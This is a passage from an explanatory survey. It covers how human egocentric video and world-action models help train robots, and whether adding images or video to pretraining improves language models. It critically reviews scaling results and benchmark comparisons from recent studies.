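The most direct solution is to estimate the movement of the hands and treat it as the missing action. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, use software that works out how the wearer's head moved and then locates 21 points on each hand. From these they calculate the motion of the wrist:

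ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹ · W(t)

W(t) is the wrist's position and orientation at time t, and W(0) is its starting position and orientation. If a wrist moves 15 centimetres forward, the target is 15 centimetres forward wherever the person was standing, and a robot arm can make the same movement with quite different joints. For the fingers, another program finds the joint angles that make a 22-joint robot hand best match the human hand. A simple gripper needs only one number, which *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the distance between thumb and index finger. If 1 centimetre counts as closed and 11 as open, a 6-centimetre gap means the gripper should be half open.

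Hand positions estimated from ordinary video are noisy, so some collectors track the hands while filming. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry, along with the position of every finger joint. Older collections such as Ego4D are larger but lack this tracking and do not focus on handling objects.

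Much of the footage is unusable for training. Ma and colleagues kept 50,000 of about 104,000 hours from five public collections after removing clips with hidden hands, jumps in the estimated motion or long pauses. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept about 1,850 of 18,000 hours. At these rates, Jang's 100 million hours might yield 10 to 50 million usable hours.

Another solution is to infer hidden actions from the video, as the first Genie did for platform games. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, an overview of the field, lists a method called LAPA that learns action-like codes from video without any robot labels. Connecting those codes to real commands then takes some robot data. This approach works even when software cannot track the hands, but the codes may also capture changes that the person did not cause, such as camera movement. A third approach is to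 pretrain a model to predict the video itself and then teach it to act.

### EgoScale's 20,854 hours

In EgoScale, Zheng and colleagues used hand tracking to train a VLA on 20,854 hours of human video covering 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes. They then trained it on five difficult tasks for a two-armed robot with 22-joint hands, including separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. Most of these tasks had 100 robot demonstrations.

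To measure the effect of scale, they pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The robot's average task score, which gives credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 with the smallest amount to 0.71 with the largest. The error in predicting the hand movements of people in held-out videos followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

where D is the number of hours. The fit is almost perfect (R² = 0.998), but the formula as printed cannot be right, because it gives a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours. It makes sense if D counts thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested. The conclusion that error fell by equal amounts for equal multiples of data does not depend on this.

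The researchers also added a middle stage with about 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot recordings, filmed with matching cameras on the same kinds of tabletop task. After this stage, the model reached an average score of 0.88 on folding a shirt with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and 0.55 on unscrewing bottles with one robot demonstration per bottle. Models that lacked either the large pretraining or the middle stage failed. Human video therefore greatly reduced the robot data needed for a new task, but the model still needed a few hours of recordings that showed how human and robot movements correspond.

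### World-action models

A VLA learns to go straight from an observation o and an instruction l to an action a. A world-action model (WAM) starts from a video generator instead of a vision-language model and also predicts what the scene will look like, v:

p(v, a | o, l) = p(v | o, l) · p(a | o, l, v)

The first factor is the probability of a future video given the scene and the instruction. The second is the probability of the actions given that future. For example, a generator trained on captioned video has already learned what picking up a mug looks like, so the model needs robot data mainly to learn which commands make a particular arm do it. Some WAMs generate the video before the actions, and some generate both together. Others use the generator's internal representation and don't generate video while the robot is running, which saves time.

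UniPi proposed much the same approach in 2023, but VLAs dominated robotics for the next two years. The NVIDIA overview suggests that interest returned because VLAs had stalled. VLAs have to learn how to turn instructions into movement from scarce robot data, and that training can erode what they learned earlier. Better video generators probably helped too, since many recent WAMs build on Wan, a family of open video models described in 2025.

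The overview presents the advantages of WAMs as hypotheses not yet backed by clean, matched comparisons. In a small experiment, its author gave Google's Veo 3.1 one picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. The arm moved smoothly towards both objects in the right order, but it never pushed the lever fully down, and its two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand.

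DreamZero, which Jang helped develop, is better evidence because it controls real robots. It is a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions in one pass. According to Jang, it attempts tasks that no robot in its training data had performed, such as untying shoelaces, ironing and shaking hands. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or another robot, without action labels, improved performance by a relative 42%, enough to raise a 40% success rate to about 57%. The model adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of unstructured practice data. But the cameras had to have similar viewpoints, and Jang concedes that the robot usually attempts the right motion without completing it accurately or reliably.

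Direct comparisons do not clearly favour either design. Yuan and colleagues trained a WAM and a VLA on the same data. The WAM succeeded slightly more often in a simulated kitchen (45.4% against 43.8%), but the VLA's errors fell more as human data increased. The two models also differed greatly in size. In results compiled by Ma and colleagues, WAMs hold the top places on one simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, and a VLA leads on another, RoboDojo.

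### Open-HumanWAM from 100 to 50,000 hours

Ma and colleagues carried out the most detailed public test of how WAMs benefit from human video, and released the data and code. About four-fifths of their 50,000 hours of human video is internet footage from the HumanNet collection. They built a WAM from a 5-billion-parameter Wan video generator and pretrained versions of it on different amounts of this video, with no robot data. They then trained every version on the same 2,500 robot demonstrations, 50 for each of RoboTwin's 50 two-armed tabletop tasks, and counted successes in 2,500 simulated attempts per test.

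All the demonstrations have the same plain background and lighting. In those conditions human video made almost no difference to the version that generates video before choosing actions. Its success rate stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% for every amount of human video, and was 87.9% with none. Human video helped when the scenes changed:

| Test conditions | No human video | 100 hours | 5,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
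|---|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 29.2% | 49.1% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| New surfaces, clutter, lighting and table height | 7.7% | 21.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |

A version that does not use predicted video showed the same pattern up to 10,000 hours. But Ma and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each test using that test's own results, which inflates every score. They also gave larger datasets more compute, up to 16 times as many examples per training step, so the curves combine the effects of data and compute. They report that models trained on small datasets stopped improving early and sometimes got worse with further training, so extra compute alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

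Task variety mattered for human video, as it did for robot recordings. Two series of datasets grew towards the same 5,000-hour collection, but at 100 hours one covered 62 tasks and the other 2,288. Success rose more steeply in the series that added tasks as it added hours, which Ma and colleagues take as a reason to scale variety along with duration. Since both series end at the same point, the steeper line must start lower. Its fitted slope implies that, on the hardest test, 100 hours covering few tasks were about 8 points worse than 100 hours covering many.

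Training on video also worked less well without estimated hand movements. A model trained on 1,000 hours of video only to predict frames succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with new backgrounds. When half the video was labelled with hand movements, the success rate was 34.8%. Dreamer 4 needed only a small amount of labelling in Minecraft, but this result weakens the hope that unlabelled footage will be enough. However, software can estimate the labels wherever the hands are visible.

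From 500 hours upwards, models pretrained on human video did better than models pretrained on the same number of hours of robot recordings. A model pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video also outperformed one pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data, scoring 25.9% against 22.4% on the hardest test. The robot recordings came from only three collections and showed different robots from the one in the test, so their lack of variety may explain much of the difference. Human video also reduced the number of demonstrations needed in tests with new backgrounds, where a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of it did better after five demonstrations per task than a model without human video did after 50.

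### What a log-linear law costs

The success rates fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

S = a + b · log₁₀ H

S is the success rate, H is the number of hours, and a and b are constants. Multiplying H by ten adds 1 to its logarithm, so S rises by b points, and doubling H adds about 0.3b. Each further gain of b points therefore takes ten times as many additional hours as the one before. On the hardest test, going from 5,000 to 50,000 hours added 10.7 points. The table extrapolates from that gain, and only its first two rows are measurements.

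| Hours of human video | Success on the hardest test | Hours added | Hours per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 43% | 45,000 | 4,200 |
| 500,000 | 54% | 450,000 | 42,000 |
| 5 million | 64% | 4.5 million | 420,000 |
| 50 million | 75% | 45 million | 4.2 million |

Jang's 100 million hours would bring success to about 78%, or 69% using the average slope over the whole range from 100 hours. The line must eventually bend, since success can't exceed 100%. EgoScale's task score rose by about 0.095 with each doubling, and at that rate would reach its maximum at about 170,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues write that they see "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true of each doubling, but each additional hour still adds less than the one before.

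Large increases in the hours of human video are affordable while each hour costs little. At $25 an hour, the wage assumed earlier for a robot operator, the next step's 450,000 hours would cost about $11 million, and the following step's 4.5 million hours would cost about $113 million. If curation discards half the hours, these costs double. Dyna Robotics has already trained a WAM called Dyna-2 on one million hours and reported in August 2026 that the model's predictions of robot actions followed a scaling law, according to Ma and colleagues.

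Improving the training recipe can help more than several of these steps. The base version of the finished model, HumanWAM-Vanilla, used the same 50,000 hours but added wrist cameras and trained for longer on the robot demonstrations. It succeeded in 92.08% of attempts in the training conditions and 68.88% in the hardest ones, 26 points above the figure in the scaling test. In another comparison, a model pretrained on 1,000 hours scored 28.6% on the hardest test, while similar models scored at least 51.5% after the researchers randomly altered colour and lighting in the robot images. If that alteration caused the difference, it helped more than increasing the amount of human video a hundredfold would, and it required almost no extra resources.

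The gains also appeared on a real two-armed robot. On four tasks, including folding towels and tidying a desk, human video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions. With a different tablecloth or different lighting, the model without human video succeeded once in 40 attempts, and HumanWAM-Vanilla succeeded 27 times.

### Combining human and robot data

HumanWAM-Vanilla needs to train on demonstrations from the robot it will control before it can work. To test whether a model could work without them, Ma and colleagues built HumanWAM-Goal, a larger WAM that also receives a picture of the desired result. They trained it on up to 14,618 hours of robot data, then added human video while keeping the robot data fixed.

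| Training data | RoboTwin, no demonstrations | RoboTwin's hardest test after demonstrations | 20 tasks on a real robot, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,618 robot hours | 11.5% | 70.8% | 20.0% |
| plus 15,901 human hours | 13.2% | 71.7% | 26.0% |
| plus 45,938 human hours | 13.9% | 74.4% | 30.5% |

With demonstrations, success on the hardest test stopped improving at about 8,500 hours of robot data, but adding human video raised it further. Without demonstrations, most of the improvement came from robot data. Increasing robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised success on RoboTwin from 2.8% to 11.5%, while adding 45,938 hours of human video raised it by only 2.5 percentage points. Human video is therefore a better substitute for varied practice than for experience of controlling a robot.

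Too much human video may also crowd out the robot data. When the researchers made half of every training batch robot data, the success rate on the ten hard real-robot tasks rose from 19% to 27%. On the ten easy tasks it fell from 42% to 31%, so the overall average was slightly lower. With ten attempts per task, the results for single tasks are erratic. The success rate for grasping and lifting a block was 80% with robot data alone, 30% with the most human video, and 90% with balanced batches.

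Ma and colleagues also report 84.60% on RoboTwin's hardest test for HumanWAM-Goal, but that version used altered images and a refined recipe as well as more data. In the controlled comparison, adding human video raised the score from 70.8% to 74.4%.

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, found a different kind of dependence on robot data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used only about 14 hours of human video, and used it for final training instead of pretraining. They treated people as one more type of robot, predicting the movement of the hands and a written description of each small step. Half of the training mixture was this video, and half was robot data for the most similar task. Each test included something that only the human video had shown:

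| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | the kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | the kitchen tools | 53 | 63 |
| Putting eggs into cartons | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The figures for clearing the table are scores for correctly placed objects, and those for eggs measure how accurately the robot sorted them.

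These gains appeared only when the model had first trained on robot data from many tasks, scenes and robot bodies. Without that pretraining, the network represented human and robot recordings as separate clusters, which overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied. Kareer and colleagues infer that a model has to learn what different bodies have in common before it can learn from human video. If so, human video makes a large robot dataset more useful but does not replace it. The much larger pretraining runs in EgoScale and Open-HumanWAM show that enough human video can help without robot pretraining, but both still needed robot recordings afterwards.

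### Fingers, force and touch

Human video may be less useful for fine movements than for reaching. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of their 1,850 hours. The error in predicting how far a robot's wrist would move fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and the robot dataset. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position showed no consistent decline. In the simulated kitchen, the success rate rose by about 6 percentage points for both models. With 240 attempts per model, that difference could be due to chance.

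This conflicts with EgoScale, where human video helped a robot sort cards and use a syringe. Yuan and colleagues used less than a tenth as much data and represented fingers by the positions of their tips, while EgoScale used joint angles by default. Zheng and colleagues had also tried fingertip positions but got inconsistent results, because small errors could imply impossible angles for the robot's joints. EgoScale also measured its scaling law on human hands, while Yuan's group measured error on robot hands, and a model can improve on the first measure without improving much on the second. The amount of video needed for dexterity therefore remains unclear.

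Even perfect tracking would leave out force and touch. A hand can look the same whether it is holding an egg or crushing a can, so a robot that copies only the hand's shape may grip too hard or too softly. Jang accepts this objection but hopes that a model trained on a lot of video will need only a little touch data, just as DreamZero needed little action data. He says that nobody has yet demonstrated this. To supply the missing touch information, *Ego2Contact* (2026) predicts touch from egocentric video, and *Ego2Real* (2026) uses demonstrations that record touch along with images.

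Recording touch requires equipment such as special gloves, which weakens the case for human video because, as Jang points out, collection then depends again on dedicated workers with purpose-built devices. He suggests that consumer smart glasses could make egocentric video a by-product of daily life, but this raises the privacy problems that Chatellier describes, and glasses do not measure how hard someone is squeezing.

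### Skills beyond the hands

Open-HumanWAM and EgoScale measure only physical tasks, and HumanWAM-Goal keeps the component that reads instructions frozen, so training on human video could not have improved its language ability. RoboDojo includes some tasks that require remembering earlier events or doing simple sums. HumanWAM-Vanilla averaged 14.17% across the whole benchmark, and Ma and colleagues attribute much of the gap between it and the best systems to its lack of memory and reasoning modules.

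Human video might affect a model's reasoning more if the model learned from it through text. The *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that converts egocentric video into questions and answers about objects, depth, movement and how people carry out actions. A vision-language model trains on these before it learns to control a robot. The aim is better robot control, but such a model can also answer questions unrelated to robots, so developers could test whether the training changes its mathematics and coding.

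## Adding images and video to the training of language models

A clean test of whether visual data improves general cognitive capability needs two models trained on the same text, with only one also trained on images or video. In 2026, three studies trained models from scratch in roughly this way, and a fourth trained existing models on visual exercises. None of the four combined video with a full set of text-based tests, but they address the question more directly than the robot experiments do.

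Native multimodal pretraining trains one model from scratch on text and visual data together, so researchers can leave out the visual data and see what changes. Most models that accept pictures do not allow this comparison, because their developers attach an image encoder to a finished language model. That model has learned its language, and perhaps much of its reasoning, before it is trained on any pictures.

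### One model for text and video

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained such models at Meta and New York University. LeCun is one of the paper's senior authors. Each model reads a single sequence in which text and video frames can follow one another. For text it predicts the next token. For a frame it learns to remove added noise, as a video generator does. Training minimises

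L = L_text + 3 · L_vision

where L_text is the ordinary language-model loss and L_vision is the error in restoring frames. Text and visual tokens share the attention layers, which let tokens exchange information, but each kind then passes through its own set of processing layers. The models have 2.3 billion parameters, of which any one token uses 1.5 billion.

The baseline model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. The other models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion visual tokens, which came from raw video, captioned web images, or a mixture of the two plus videos labelled with actions. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, 520 billion tokens is about 564,000 hours of video if no footage repeats, more than half the amount used to train V-JEPA 2.

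A frozen encoder called SigLIP 2, which other researchers had already trained on images and text, compresses each frame before it enters the model. The experiment therefore tests what video adds to a language model that already has a good visual encoder.

### The effect on perplexity

Tong and colleagues measured language ability by perplexity, which is the language-model loss on a different scale:

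perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss per token, using natural logarithms, on text the model was not trained on. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.02, the average loss is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if it had given each token a probability of one in ten. Lower perplexity is better, and a 1% fall in perplexity corresponds to a fall of about 0.01 in loss.

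One test collection came from the same web text as the training data, and the other, called Notes, resembled it less. On the web text, the model trained on text and raw video did slightly better than the text-only model. On Notes, every model trained on a mixture did slightly worse than the text-only model. If the added data improved general capability, the gain should be at least as large on Notes as on the web text, and it was not.

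The video model also used twice the computation for its small gain on familiar text, processing 1.04 trillion tokens to the baseline's 520 billion. The baseline would almost certainly have improved more if it had been trained on another 520 billion tokens of text. The result shows that video does little harm to language learning, which is useful to a developer who wants one model to do both, but it gives no reason to add video to improve language.

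Captioned web images harmed perplexity more than video did, giving the worst result of any mixture. Tong and colleagues suspected that the wording of the captions was the cause. They compared three sets of captions with the ordinary training text by measuring the cosine distance between average text embeddings, where 0 means the same direction. The original web captions scored 0.196, captions from a stock-photo collection 0.215, and captions rewritten by a vision-language model 0.286. Perplexity was higher with the more distant captions, especially on Notes. Three caption sets are few, but the explanation is plausible, because millions of captions like "Brown dog on wet grass beside a red ball" would train the model on an unusual style of English.

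A later part of the study compared models at equal compute, counted as 10²¹ FLOP.

| Model | Perplexity on familiar text | Perplexity on Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, text only | 13.6 | 23.8 |
| Dense, text and visual data | 13.3 | 23.7 |
| Sparse, text only | 12.0 | – |
| Sparse, text and visual data | 12.3 | – |

A sparse model, or mixture of experts, has many blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. On familiar text, adding visual data lowered the dense model's loss by about 0.02 and raised the sparse model's by about the same amount, so the effect is probably close to zero. By comparison, giving text and visual tokens separate processing layers, with no change to the data, cut perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 in another of the group's tests.

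Adding text to the training data helped models with images much more than adding images helped them with text. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of text and image data, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. For any fixed amount of image data, adding text improved the pictures the models generated. Part of the reason is that the tests ask for pictures that match a written description. Still, the result matches robotics, where knowledge learned from text has improved physical skill more clearly than the reverse.

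### How much more data vision needs

To see how best to spend a larger budget, Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each level of compute, C, and recorded which size, N, and how many tokens, D, gave the lowest loss. The best choices followed

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

because compute is proportional to N times D. They fitted the exponents separately for predicting text and for restoring images.

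| Model | Task | a | b | Extra tokens for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 11 times |
| Dense | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 | 18 times |
| Sparse | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 15 times |
| Sparse | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 | 19 times |

In a dense model, the ideal amount of visual data grows faster than the ideal amount of text as the model gets larger. The ideal ratio of visual data to text rises 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. The developer of a dense model therefore has to train too little on vision or too much on language. Sparse models reduce this conflict. The same calculation with their exponents gives increases of about 5-fold and 10-fold over the same ranges.

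These numbers are encouraging for the hope that video can absorb more compute, but they describe how to get better at restoring pictures. A company that followed them would spend a growing share of its budget on visual prediction, and the perplexity results suggest that this would do little to improve the model's language performance. The image fits also come from tests on still pictures, so the exponents for video could differ.

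### Navigation learned from general video

In the study, transfer was strongest on a physical task. Tong and colleagues used recordings of small robots driving around. Each example contains four frames, a movement written as text (a distance forward and an angle of turn) and the resulting view, which the model has to predict. For navigation, a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC's compares 120 possible sequences of eight movements and averages the five whose predicted final view is closest to the goal.

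A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings and 50 billion tokens of general data planned better routes than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the recordings alone. Raw video helped most, but captioned images and even plain text helped too. Another test kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation recordings from 0.1% to 25%. Performance did not improve noticeably once the share reached about 1%, or 2 billion tokens.

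The model also responded to commands it had not been trained on, such as "get out of the shadow!" The researchers showed examples of this but did not report a success rate. On visual questions, training on 20 billion tokens of question-answering data and 80 billion tokens of other data, such as unlabelled video, gave better results than training on 100 billion tokens of question-answering data.

These results agree with those from Dreamer 4 and from human video, where general footage also reduced the amount of labelled data a model needed. But navigation and answering questions about pictures are both visual tasks. Tong and colleagues did not test mathematics, programming or verbal reasoning, so perplexity is their only evidence about general capability.

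### The compute penalty

*Beyond Language Modeling* gives the impression that mixed and text-only training perform almost equally well. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, measured the difference. The study trained sparse models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, meaning parameters that a single token uses. Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Some also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of web pages with images and captioned images, so their ratio of multimodal to text tokens, r, was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

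These models take images as input but don't predict them. A single layer turns each 32-by-32-pixel patch into a vector, with no separate encoder, and the loss counts only text tokens. The image is context that may help the model predict the words around it.

Wu and colleagues fitted the usual scaling law to the text-only loss of each mixture. They assumed that every mixture has the same floor and the same exponent, and let only the constant C₀ differ. To match the loss of a text-only model, a mixture then needs a fixed fraction, Γ, of that model's compute on its ordinary text:

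Γ = C₀(mixture) / C₀(text only)

total compute needed = (1 + r) · Γ · (compute of the text-only model)

When r = 0.2, Γ is 0.915. If the text-only model used 1,000 units of compute, the mixed model reaches the same text loss after using 915 units on ordinary text and a fifth of that, 183 units, on documents with images. The total is 1,098 units, 9.8% more than the text-only model used.

| Multimodal ratio | Compute on ordinary text | Compute on documents with images | Total | Text compute saved per unit spent on images |
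|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | – |
| 0.1 | 952 | 95 | 1,047 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 915 | 183 | 1,098 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 899 | 270 | 1,169 | 0.37 |

If the documents with images taught nothing about language, the total at r = 0.2 would be 1,200. If they were as useful as ordinary text, it would be 1,000. The actual total is about halfway between, and the documents' value declines as their share increases (last column). At a fixed budget, a 9.8% penalty makes the error above the floor only about 1.9% higher, assuming an exponent of about 0.2, which is close to what the same group later measured.

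This result is evidence against images as a source of scaling for language models. At a given amount of training compute, adding text lowers the text loss, while adding images raises it. A developer who wants a model that can see may reasonably accept the higher loss, but would have no reason to add images to improve the model's language. The result need not conflict with the near-equality that Tong and colleagues report at equal compute, if their figure for text includes only the compute spent on text tokens.

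Wu and colleagues used training loss in place of a separate test. The estimate also assumes that the penalty stays at 9.8% at every scale, but it would change with scale if the mixtures have different floors or exponents. Reaching the target may also require a different model size from the one that was best for text.

The two groups also disagree about how to divide compute between model size and data. Wu and colleagues found that text favours larger models much more strongly than Tong and colleagues did, with a of about 0.65 and b of about 0.35, compared with 0.47 and 0.53. For documents with images, b rose only from 0.31 to 0.38 as the ratio went from 0.1 to 0.3. Some difference is natural, because Wu's models predict words about pictures and Tong's restore the pictures. Still, a hundredfold increase in compute would call for about 5 times as much text by Wu's estimate and 11 times by Tong's,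 so neither exponent is safe to rely on far outside the runs that produced it.

Adding images barely changed average benchmark scores. Across 16 text benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% without images and 45.5%, 45.2% and 46.0% at the three ratios. At the highest ratio, its score rose from 48.8% to 52.4% on school-level word problems (GSM8K), but fell from 26.7% to 26.3% on harder competition problems (MATH) and from 45.0% to 40.8% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH). The model trained with the most images also used 30% more compute than the text-only one, so its higher average does not clearly show that the images helped.

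### Pictures replaced by blanks

Adding documents with images gives the model pictures, along with the captions and articles that accompany them. The same group separated the two in October. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models at each of the same six sizes, with the multimodal ratio fixed at 0.3. One model in each pair received the real images. The other received the same documents, in the same order and at the same length, but with a blank padding token in place of every image patch. If a page shows a cup on a shelf above the words "the blue cup is on the top shelf", both models learn from the words but only one receives the image of the cup.

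Adding images to training made no measurable difference to the loss on ordinary text. Models trained with images had losses from 0.095% lower to 0.128% higher than their partners trained without them, and averaged 0.006% lower. At a loss of 2.5, a gap of 0.128% is about 0.003. The fitted scaling curves have the same exponent, 0.198, and almost the same floor, 1.829 with images and 1.831 without. The best division of compute between parameters and tokens was also nearly the same.

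This also explains most of the July result, in which documents with images replaced some ordinary text and were worth about half as much per token. Since the images don't improve the text loss, that value must have come from the words in those documents. A developer could delete the images and keep the text without worsening the text loss.

Pictures did help the model predict the words that accompany them, and they helped more as compute increased. The relative gap between the padded model's loss and its partner's, G, followed

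G ∝ C^0.256

where C is the compute spent on documents with images. The gap was about 3.4% at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 8.1% at 2.5 × 10²⁰. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.8. This is a scaling trend for visual data of the kind that optimists hope for, but it concerns text about pictures, which the model can see only if somebody supplies the pictures. Wu and colleagues call the effect "visual anchoring".

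Models trained with and without images had similar average scores on 15 text benchmarks, at all model sizes and throughout training. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with images did better at coding, general knowledge questions and common sense, so it must have done worse on other benchmarks. Chance would also produce differences of this kind.

The padded model is trained with as much compute as its partner, but part of that compute is used on blanks. This makes it a good control for measuring what pictures teach, but it doesn't show what the same compute could have achieved with more text. A third model trained on extra text in those positions would test this, and the July penalty suggests that it would do best on language.

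### Spatial reasoning in words

Spatial problems are the main exception to the level scores. The July study included the text-only parts of SpatialEval, in which a model reads a description of a maze or map and answers questions about routes and positions. The models trained with images (ratio 0.3) did better than the text-only ones at most sizes.

| Active parameters | Text only | Text and images | Difference |
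|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2% | 27.9% | −0.3 |
| 128 million | 27.9% | 30.2% | +2.3 |
| 340 million | 26.4% | 32.4% | +6.0 |
| 590 million | 29.9% | 38.9% | +9.1 |
| 874 million | 32.7% | 33.1% | +0.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 41.4% | +5.5 |

Wu and colleagues report that the advantage of training with images grows with scale, but their results are noisy. The advantage nearly vanishes at 874 million parameters and then returns. Scores also fluctuate during training. The largest text-only model scored 40.3% after 225 billion tokens and 36.0% after 250 billion, so a comparison one checkpoint earlier would have given a quite different result. Averaging the last three checkpoints of each run gives 38.1% for text alone and 42.2% with images, a gap of about 4 points.

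The October study tested this more carefully, using 15 text-only spatial benchmarks in six groups, with the padded models as controls. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with images averaged 44.3% and the padded one 39.9%. The model trained with images scored higher at five of the six sizes, but the gap showed no clear trend with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters, about 1.2 at 590 and 874 million, and 4.4 at 3 billion.

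Scaling on text improved spatial reasoning much more than adding images did. The padded models, which trained without images, rose from 15.1% at the smallest size to 39.9% at the largest, a gain of almost 25 points. Images added about 4 points more. The gain from text alone is evidence against the view that a model must see in order to reason about space.

Averaged over the training of the largest model, images added 2.9 points on locating objects, 3.0 on navigation and 5.2 on symbolic planning. On the other three groups of tasks (spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense), the average difference was 0.6 points or less in either direction. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tasks with gains require keeping track of an arrangement and updating it, while the others can often be solved with verbal rules or remembered facts. They present this as an interpretation because the categories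 overlap.

Blocksworld is the best example of a task that improved when images were added to training. The model reads a description of some stacked blocks and must list the moves that produce a required arrangement. One illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. The largest model solved 27.6% of the problems when trained with images and 21.0% when trained without them. On problems with five to twelve blocks, it solved 16.6% with images and 13.0% without. No model trained with images that had 590 million parameters or fewer solved any of these problems.

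About 73% of the padded model's legal but unsuccessful plans had fewer moves than the shortest possible solution, compared with 44% for the model trained with images. The model trained with images broke the rules more often, attempting 882 moves whose conditions were not met, against 427 for the padded model. A typical mistake was to put block A on block B too early, which left B covered when it had to move onto C. So training with images may have helped the model form a fuller plan without helping it check each step.

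This is the best evidence from any of the studies that visual data can improve reasoning in words, because the control differs only in the content of the pictures. But Wu and colleagues have not repeated the runs from different random starting points, and they warn that their fits do not show that the results would replicate. The training data also included still images but no video. Video might help more because it shows how arrangements change, which the three groups with gains seem to need, but nobody has run the padded comparison with video.

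### Training on before-and-after scenes

Developers can also add visual data after pretraining. In *WOVEN* (October 2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing vision-language models on questions about a starting scene, an action and the resulting scene. A model may have to choose the picture that follows from an action, identify the action that led from one picture to another, work out what would have happened after a different action, or put shuffled frames in order. The group made the scenes with the video generator Wan2.2, because real footage rarely shows two different actions starting from the same moment. The dataset has 36,076 multiple-choice questions, including 22,728 for training.

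People answered 92.3% of the questions correctly. The best of 38 vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 65.8%. On questions about which frames come directly before and after a given one, it scored 27.0%, little better than guessing among four options.

Training closed most of the gap on similar questions. Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 26.4% to 89.3%, and to 88.2% in two types of scene that it had not trained on. But when the researchers altered the starting scene and kept the action and question the same, it scored only 38.3%. It should have scored much higher if it had learned to work out what an action does to a particular scene, so it seems to have learned largely what the action usually does.

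In the headline result, training improved 22 of 26 outside benchmarks by more than 2 percentage points, and by up to 27.3. That count combines 11 separate training runs, each on a subset of about 2,000 items, and includes any benchmark that at least one run improved. With so many tries, some successes will be luck. If a useless subset had a 10% chance of appearing to raise a given score by 2 points, at least one of 11 would do so 69% of the time. Training a single model on everything improved 12 of the 26, a fairer figure for someone who wants one model. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the subset runs included a round of reinforcement learning that the full run lacked.

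Other evidence supports some real transfer. Subsets that produced larger gains on WOVEN's own questions also produced larger average gains outside it (a correlation of 0.86 over the 11 subsets). When Fan and colleagues kept the training budget fixed and replaced 30% to 50% of a task's own examples with WOVEN items, accuracy stayed about the same.

Their most useful finding is where transfer stops. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on WOVEN's own test after training on four of the subsets.

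| Training subset | Camera motion | Handling objects | Passive physical events | Adjacent frames in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion, cause and effect | +33.0 | +39.8 | +5.1 | +0.2 |
| Handling objects, cause and effect | +3.9 | +61.4 | +8.2 | +2.3 |
| Passive events, physical outcomes | −1.2 | +9.6 | +27.4 | −1.5 |
| Passive events, order in time | +7.1 | +2.3 | +8.4 | +30.6 |

Learning what happens when a camera moves helped a model predict what happens when a hand moves an object, but learning from hand movements barely helped with camera movements. Neither kind of training helped much with events that nobody causes, such as a ball falling, or with the order of frames. The kind of reasoning a question required predicted gains on outside benchmarks better than the kind of action it showed. Fan and colleagues conclude that developers should train directly for order in time and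 teach static perception, such as recognising what is in a picture, separately.

WOVEN's training transferred more widely than fine-tuning video generators on synthetic puzzles did, but all 26 outside benchmarks use pictures or video. The results show that practice with visual change improves other visual tasks, but not whether it improves text-only tasks. The training scenes also reproduce the generator's mistakes about physics.

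### Abstract data without pictures

Some researchers briefly train a small language model on abstract data before training it on ordinary text, which is much cheaper than adding images or video. A program generates the data, for example sequences to copy, reverse or sort, or brackets that have to balance, so it contains no facts about the world. They report that this improves some kinds of reasoning in small models.

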